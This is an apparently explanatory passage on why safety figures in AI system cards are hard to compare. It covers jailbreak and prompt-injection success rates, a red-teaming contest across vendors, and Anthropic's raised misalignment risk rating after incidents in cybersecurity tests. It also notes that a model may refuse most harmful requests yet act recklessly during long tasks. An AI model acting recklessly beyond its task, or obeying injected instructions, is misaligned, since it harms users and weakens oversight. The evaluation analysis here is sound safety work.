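Anthropic regularly replaces its test prompts, so readers can't track the effect of thinking from one card to the next. Sonnet 4.6 didn't change between February and June 2026, but its average attack success rate on harmful requests rose from about 0.6% to 2.3%. In the browser tests with thinking on, successful injections rose from 0.2% of attempts to 50.7% because Anthropic switched to new scenarios with attacks by professional testers. Only comparisons within a single test are reliable, and even those can favor one model. For example, Anthropic's partner trained the June coding attacker against Sonnet 4.6 but not against Sonnet 5.

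Comparisons with OpenAI and Google models have the same problem, and each company also sets reasoning effort differently. In a week-long contest that Anthropic ran with Gray Swan, 0.19% of the injection attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, compared with 3.08% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 6.66% against Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both ran at high effort, so the contest didn't measure how much robustness either loses when it thinks less. Companies also differ in how much they publish. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, calls OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading Anthropic's much longer ones. The gaps between modes described here all come from Claude models, and another company's training could produce larger or smaller gaps.

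High scores on single requests also don't measure some of the behavior that most concerns developers. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low", and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. It had already discussed the change in its August 2026 Risk Report. A model can refuse nearly every harmful request with thinking on or off and still act recklessly during a long task, so a small difference in refusals doesn't mean that thinking has an equally small effect on long tasks.

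Anthropic could test this more directly using the "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack the training against harmful behavior and which it already uses to measure dangerous abilities. It could run the harmful and harmless prompts on a helpful-only version, on the base model, and on the finished model with thinking on and off. Comparing the responses would show whether turning thinking off makes Claude behave more like the base model or the helpful-only version.
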